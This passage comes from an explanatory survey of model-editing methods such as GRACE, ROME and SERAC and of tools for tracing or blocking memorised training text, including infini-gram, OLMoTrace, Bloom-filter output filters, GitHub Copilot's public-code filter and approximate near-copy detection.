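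Longer passages are harder to edit than single facts. In *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models edited with any of the existing methods tested lost their general abilities within 100 to 200 edits. Models edited with ManiEdit, which also changes the weights, stayed within 1–2% of the original model on most general tests after 500 edits.

### Tests closer to real use

Many published success rates come from lenient tests. The tester supplies the correct earlier words of the answer while the model predicts each next word, and cuts the answer off at the right length. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead let models write and end their own answers, and had another language model judge the answers. They made one correction at a time to Llama 2, using questions it had originally got wrong.

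GRACE's success rate fell from 98.3% under the lenient test to 1.2% under the realistic one, and WISE's fell from 99.8% to 21.6%. ROME's fell less, from 95.5% to 58.5%. GRACE and WISE fell so far mainly because the models often gave the right answer and then continued with false information. In a separate test on Llama 3 that kept the lenient scoring, placing instructions before the question reduced GRACE's success from 99.8% to 41.2% and ROME's from 98.5% to 93.0%.

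ROME's advantage applies to single corrections. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate across the methods was only about 10%. This comparison did not include HoReN, which appeared later. Fang and colleagues took their measures from earlier editing studies, so HoReN's high scores may also fall under realistic testing.

*In-Cell Learning* compared GRACE with MEMIT on 507 test questions. When all the questions were used as edits, GRACE answered 91.1% correctly and MEMIT 22.7%. When only 108 were used as edits, GRACE scored 2.0%, the same as the unedited model, and MEMIT scored 9.5%. Even with every question in its list, GRACE missed some because similarly worded questions had nearby keys and later entries displaced earlier ones.

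*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example of how differently the methods can fail. The model received many edits, one of which changed a man's citizenship from American to Canadian. With GRACE, it responded that it had no information about the man but still answered a question about the Tudor dynasty correctly. With WISE, it answered "Canada" to unrelated historical questions, and with a version of ROME, it produced gibberish. GRACE's failure is the least harmful of these for an operator who mainly fears new errors, but it leaves the man's citizenship uncorrected.

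### What an auditor can do with the list

People can't read the vectors in a GRACE entry, so whoever maintains the list should store the original question, the corrected answer, the date and the author beside them. SERAC's entries are already readable text. In either system, the program can record which entry, if any, it used for each answer.

An auditor can use the locality proof to save work. Suppose they have 10,000 important questions. They can run each one as far as the GRACE layer and compare its activation with the keys. If the activation is outside every key's radius, they don't need to test the next word any further, whatever the entries contain. If the correction had been made by editing the weights instead, they would have to test all 10,000 questions again.

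The auditor also needs to know how the system measures distance. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) uses GRACE with a starting radius of 1.0 and cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. With that radius, an entry matches any activation less than 90 degrees from its key, which could be far broader than a radius of 1.0 in ordinary Euclidean distance.

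Deleting a GRACE entry removes its correction without changing the weights, but it may not restore the list's earlier behaviour. If adding the entry shrank a neighbour's radius, that radius stays small after the deletion. One entry may also serve several corrections, and in the T5 experiment each entry served about seven on average. Whoever maintains the list therefore needs a dated log of every change to a radius and of the corrections behind each entry. SERAC avoids this problem because it stores each correction separately and their order doesn't matter, so deleting one leaves the system as if nobody had added it.

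An operator who saves each edit to a model's weights can subtract one later. But the editing program calculated the later edits from weights that included the subtracted one, so the subtraction doesn't produce the model that would have existed without it.

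## Searching the training text for what a model says

A lookup can also work outside a model, by comparing what the model writes with the text it learned from. The weights don't record where a sentence came from, but if the developers kept the training text, a program can search it for the same words. A similar check can stop a model from sending a passage that appears in the training text.

### Finding a phrase among trillions of words

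Reading the whole training text for every query would take far too long, and a table of every phrase would be too big. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimate that a table of all five-token phrases in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 TB, and longer phrases would need even more. Their search engine, infini-gram, instead uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there.

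For example, number the words of "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran" from 1 to 9. The sorted list is:

| Row | Position | Text from that position on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the cat ran |
| 2 | 8 | cat ran |
| 3 | 2 | cat saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 4 | 5 | dog and the cat ran |
| 5 | 9 | ran |
| 6 | 3 | saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 7 | 7 | the cat ran |
| 8 | 1 | the cat saw the dog and the cat ran |
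| 9 | 4 | the dog and the cat ran |

Rows that begin with the same phrase are next to each other. "The cat" begins rows 7 and 8, so it occurs twice, at positions 7 and 1. To find these rows, the program compares the phrase with the middle row of the list, then repeats this with the half where the phrase belongs. A list of a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. The program stores only the positions and reads the words from the text.

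Infini-gram uses two bytes for each token and five for its position in the list, so the index for 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 10 TB. One computer with 128 processors built it in about two days. Counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, even if the phrase is 1,000 tokens long. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens in all. Counts from separate indexes can be added or subtracted, so the maintainer can include or exclude a collection without rebuilding everything, although excluding text from the index doesn't remove it from the model.

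Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the index smaller than the text in *Infini-gram mini*. They keep every 32nd position and a compressed rearrangement of the text, from which the program works out the rest. Their indexes for 46 TB of text take up 20 TB. Searches are slower, and counting the occurrences of a 1,000-byte query took 8 seconds in one collection and 25 seconds in another.

Researchers used the index to check whether web text contains the tests that developers use to compare language models. That text contained up to 40% of the entries in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. A model trained on it could score well by recalling the test, though finding an entry on the web doesn't show that a particular model trained on that entry.

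### How OLMoTrace marks up a reply

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that highlights the parts of an OLMo reply that occur word for word in that data. For the largest of the three models it supports, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

The program first finds the longest match that starts at each token of the reply. Suppose the reply contains "the cat sat" and the training text is the nine-word example. The search finds no exact match, but it ends between rows 7 and 8, where "the cat sat" would fall alphabetically. The longest match must be with one of these two rows, and both begin with "the cat". The program therefore needs only one search per starting point. It discards matches that lie inside longer ones, and it doesn't let a match continue past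 a full stop or a line break.

Many of the remaining matches are ordinary phrases, so the second step keeps only one match for every 20 tokens of the reply. To choose them, the program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. A match of five tokens that each make up 1% of the training text has a product of 10^−10. A match of two tokens that each make up one in a million tokens of the text has a product of 10^−12, so the program would keep the shorter match.

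In the third step, the program fetches up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping matches and excerpts from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents by how many words they share with the user's prompt and the reply, giving rare words more weight. It colours the most relevant documents more strongly.

The first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average for 98 replies with an average length of 458 tokens. Disk reads take up most of this time. Each token needs about 40 search steps in each of the index's 12 parts, and each step needs two reads, for a total of about 960 reads per token.

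Liu and colleagues also measured how relevant the documents were. A human expert rated the top five documents that an early version of the tool returned for each conversation, from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). The first document averaged 1.90, and the top five averaged 1.43. The language model GPT-4o rated the same documents slightly lower but mostly agreed with the expert (rank correlation 0.73). The team then used GPT-4o's ratings to improve the tool's settings. In the final version, GPT-4o rated 63% of the first documents and 55% of the top five as relevant (a score of 2 or 3).

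A user who opens the top five documents should therefore expect about two of them to be off topic. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the team seems to have tuned and tested the settings on the same 98 conversations. No human rated the final version, and the ratings measure only whether a document is on the right topic.

### Matches, causes and originality

A match proves that the phrase occurs in the training text, but not that the model learned it there. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the reply or as evidence for it.

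Many matches happen by chance, because different people write the same phrases. Liu, Min and colleagues compared human-written text with a training collection of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents from the collection that overlapped heavily with the text. For each token in the text, they found the longest run of tokens just before it that also occurred in the collection. The median run was six tokens. OLMo's training data is more than ten times larger, so chance matches there are probably longer.

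The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a stronger claim for the method, saying that OLMoTrace lets users identify and attribute memorised content. Its example is a reply about the singer Celine Dion. One match is "performing at a young age and gained", which could come from a biography of almost any singer.

Even a long and distinctive match may not be the source of what the model wrote. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool displayed ten documents with the same words. The model could have learned the date from any of them, or from others that state it differently, so it might have written the same sentence without those ten. OLMo also solved a competition problem using the calculation 10!/(4! × 6!) = 210, which appears in its training data. The match doesn't show whether the model recalled the line or worked it out.

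To show that a passage caused a reply, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without it. A benchmark described in *TRAK* (2023) comes close. Researchers test a model, train it further on a set of abstracts, and keep only the facts that it gets right afterwards but not before. The further training must have made the difference, but if several abstracts state a fact, the comparison doesn't show which one mattered. Retraining a large model without each suspected document would take far too much computation. Influence functions estimate a document's effect without retraining, but Liu and colleagues say that they also require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

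If a search of the complete training text finds no match for a phrase, the model can't have copied that exact phrase from it, but it may still have reworded or translated a passage. An auditor can't infer much from the parts of a reply that OLMoTrace leaves unmarked, since the tool hides most of the matches it finds. If a developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders can't search it.

### Storing phrases in a Bloom filter

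A program that blocks copied phrases only has to check whether a phrase is on a list, not find its source. It can use a Bloom filter, the structure that some versions of WiSARD use to save memory. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store a phrase, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a phrase, it computes the positions again and reports a match if all of those bits are 1.

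Suppose there are three hash functions. One stored phrase sets bits 2, 7 and 11, and another sets bits 4, 7 and 15. A new phrase that hashes to bits 2, 9 and 15 can't be on the list, because bit 9 is still 0. A new phrase that hashes to bits 2, 4 and 15 triggers a false alarm, because the two stored phrases together have set all three bits.

The filter never misses a stored phrase, because storing it set all its bits and nothing sets them back to 0. The rate of false alarms depends on the number of bits m, the number of stored phrases N and the number of hash functions k. Storing N phrases means choosing a position kN times, so any particular bit is still 0 with a probability of about e^(−kN/m). A new phrase causes a false alarm if all k of its bits are 1, which has a probability of about

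p = (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k.

With 10 bits per phrase and 7 hash functions, e^(−0.7) is about 0.497, so p is 0.503^7, or about 0.8%. With only 3 hash functions the rate would be 1.7%, because the program would check too few bits. With 14 it would be 1.9%, because the filter would fill up too quickly.

With the best number of hash functions, the size needed for a given rate of false alarms is

m = −N · ln p / (ln 2)²,

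so cutting false alarms to a tenth takes about 4.8 more bits per phrase. The length of the phrases doesn't matter. Ten tokens stored in full at two bytes each would take 160 bits instead of 10.

The saving makes the filter hard to audit. Nobody can list its contents, and a match doesn't show which document the phrase came from. As with WiSARD's one-bit cells, clearing a phrase's bits could also erase other phrases that share them, so removing one requires rebuilding the filter from a separate list.

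### Blocking phrases as the model writes

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that uses a Bloom filter to control a language model's output token by token. Before the model outputs a token, the program checks whether that token would complete a ten-token phrase in the filter. If so, the program sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses another. A simpler program could check the finished reply and have the model generate a new one if it contained a match, but a model that gives a memorised passage very high probability might never produce anything else.

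The filter covered the Pile, a public collection of about 800 GB of text. Ippolito and colleagues stored only phrases that occurred at least ten times, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. This took 1.6 GB, compared with 40.5 GB for storing every ten-token phrase. One processor core made 10,000 checks in about 50 milliseconds.

They then gave a model with 6 billion weights the openings of passages from its training data. Without the filter, the model continued more than 12,000 of them word for word. With the filter, it did so for four. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, so they weren't in the filter, and the result is consistent with the proof.

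This guarantee holds for any prompt, as an approved-answer bank's does. But the filter blocks only the text it lists, so the model can still write anything else, whereas a chatbot with an answer bank can send only the answers in the bank.

The filter also blocks phrases that a model should be able to repeat, such as "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974". Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers of several standard tests and found that the filter would block at least one phrase in 89% of the summaries of US bills, but in only 1% of the answers in a version of SQuAD, where most answers are shorter than ten tokens. Some of these blocks are false alarms. The false-alarm rate was about 1% per phrase, so a summary with 100 ten-token phrases would have a 63% chance of at least one. A false alarm usually does little harm because the model can choose a different word,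 but in the name of a law any other word may be wrong.

### GitHub Copilot's filter for public code

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, has a filter that developers can switch on. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) says the company introduced it that June to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. According to GitHub's current instructions, Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub, and doesn't show the suggestion if it finds "a match, or a near match".

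Users can instead allow matching suggestions and see where the code occurs. When they accept one, Copilot records any licence it found and the addresses of the files that contain the same code. A Bloom filter couldn't provide this information. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. Its index covers all public repositories on GitHub, but not private repositories or code published elsewhere. The company refreshes the index every few months, so a search can miss recent code. Copilot also doesn't check suggestions that the user has altered.

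GitHub's instructions say that the setting can block matches in "most" Copilot products. In November 2025, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, said the filter did not apply to Copilot's coding agent, which carries out programming tasks on its own. GitHub's *Supported surfaces for policies* says that some products can only annotate matches. An auditor therefore has to check both whether the setting is on and which products a company's programmers use. When Ippolito and colleagues studied the filter in 2022, GitHub had not published the filter's exact method, so outsiders could not calculate an error rate as they can for a Bloom filter.

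### Near-copies and approximate matching

Blocking exact copies still leaves near-copies, which can reproduce most of a work without matching it exactly.

Near-copies can be much more common than exact ones. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, studied the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 using 1,826 prompts already known to trigger memorised images. Only 39 of the outputs (2.1%) were pixel-level copies, and they reproduced five of the 61 memorised images. Most of the memorisation showed up in the layout of the picture. An output counted as a pixel-level copy if it was very close to the original, so a filter that required every pixel to match might have caught fewer than 39.

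Approximate matching can find more of these cases. Majhi and Bagchi compared embeddings of the images and had to decide how much similarity counts as copying, since a picture generated from a caption will somewhat resemble the original that the caption describes. In one faulty test, they compared each output with its original and with random images. This produced 596 false discoveries among 2,365 images that the model had not memorised.

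Their solution was to generate pictures from the captions of 300 such images and measure how closely they resembled their originals. If c of these 300 controls score at least as high as the image under test, that image's p-value is

(1 + c)/301.

With two such controls, for example, the p-value is 3/301, or about 1%. A standard procedure then selects images with low p-values so that, on average, no more than 5% of those selected are false alarms. It selected 36 of the 61 memorised images, compared with the five that had pixel-level copies. The 5% limit applies to the selection as a whole and doesn't guarantee that any particular image was memorised. The limit depends on the controls being comparable to the images under test.

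The result depends on which similarity score the auditor uses. The 36 images came from a test of each image's median similarity over many outputs, which finds images the model typically copies. When Majhi and Bagchi used the highest similarity, with 12 outputs per image, they found about 46, because one close copy was enough to count an image. A model could therefore pass the median test and still copy an image occasionally.

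Approximate matching also helps to trace text and code. Ippolito and colleagues counted a continuation as copied if it shared enough short word sequences with the original, and found up to twice as many copies as an exact comparison did. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which some names differed from the source. OLMoTrace did better than an approximate method on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a measure of how near the top of the results the true source appears. Each changed name breaks a long match into shorter ones that many unrelated files also contain.

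But approximate matching doesn't guarantee that the program will catch everything on the list. A Bloom filter can raise a false alarm but can't miss a stored phrase, while a similarity threshold can make both kinds of error, as it can in an answer bank. Ippolito and colleagues warn that their measure may count too many copies or too few. An operator can use both methods, blocking exact matches automatically and sending close ones to a person to compare the two texts.
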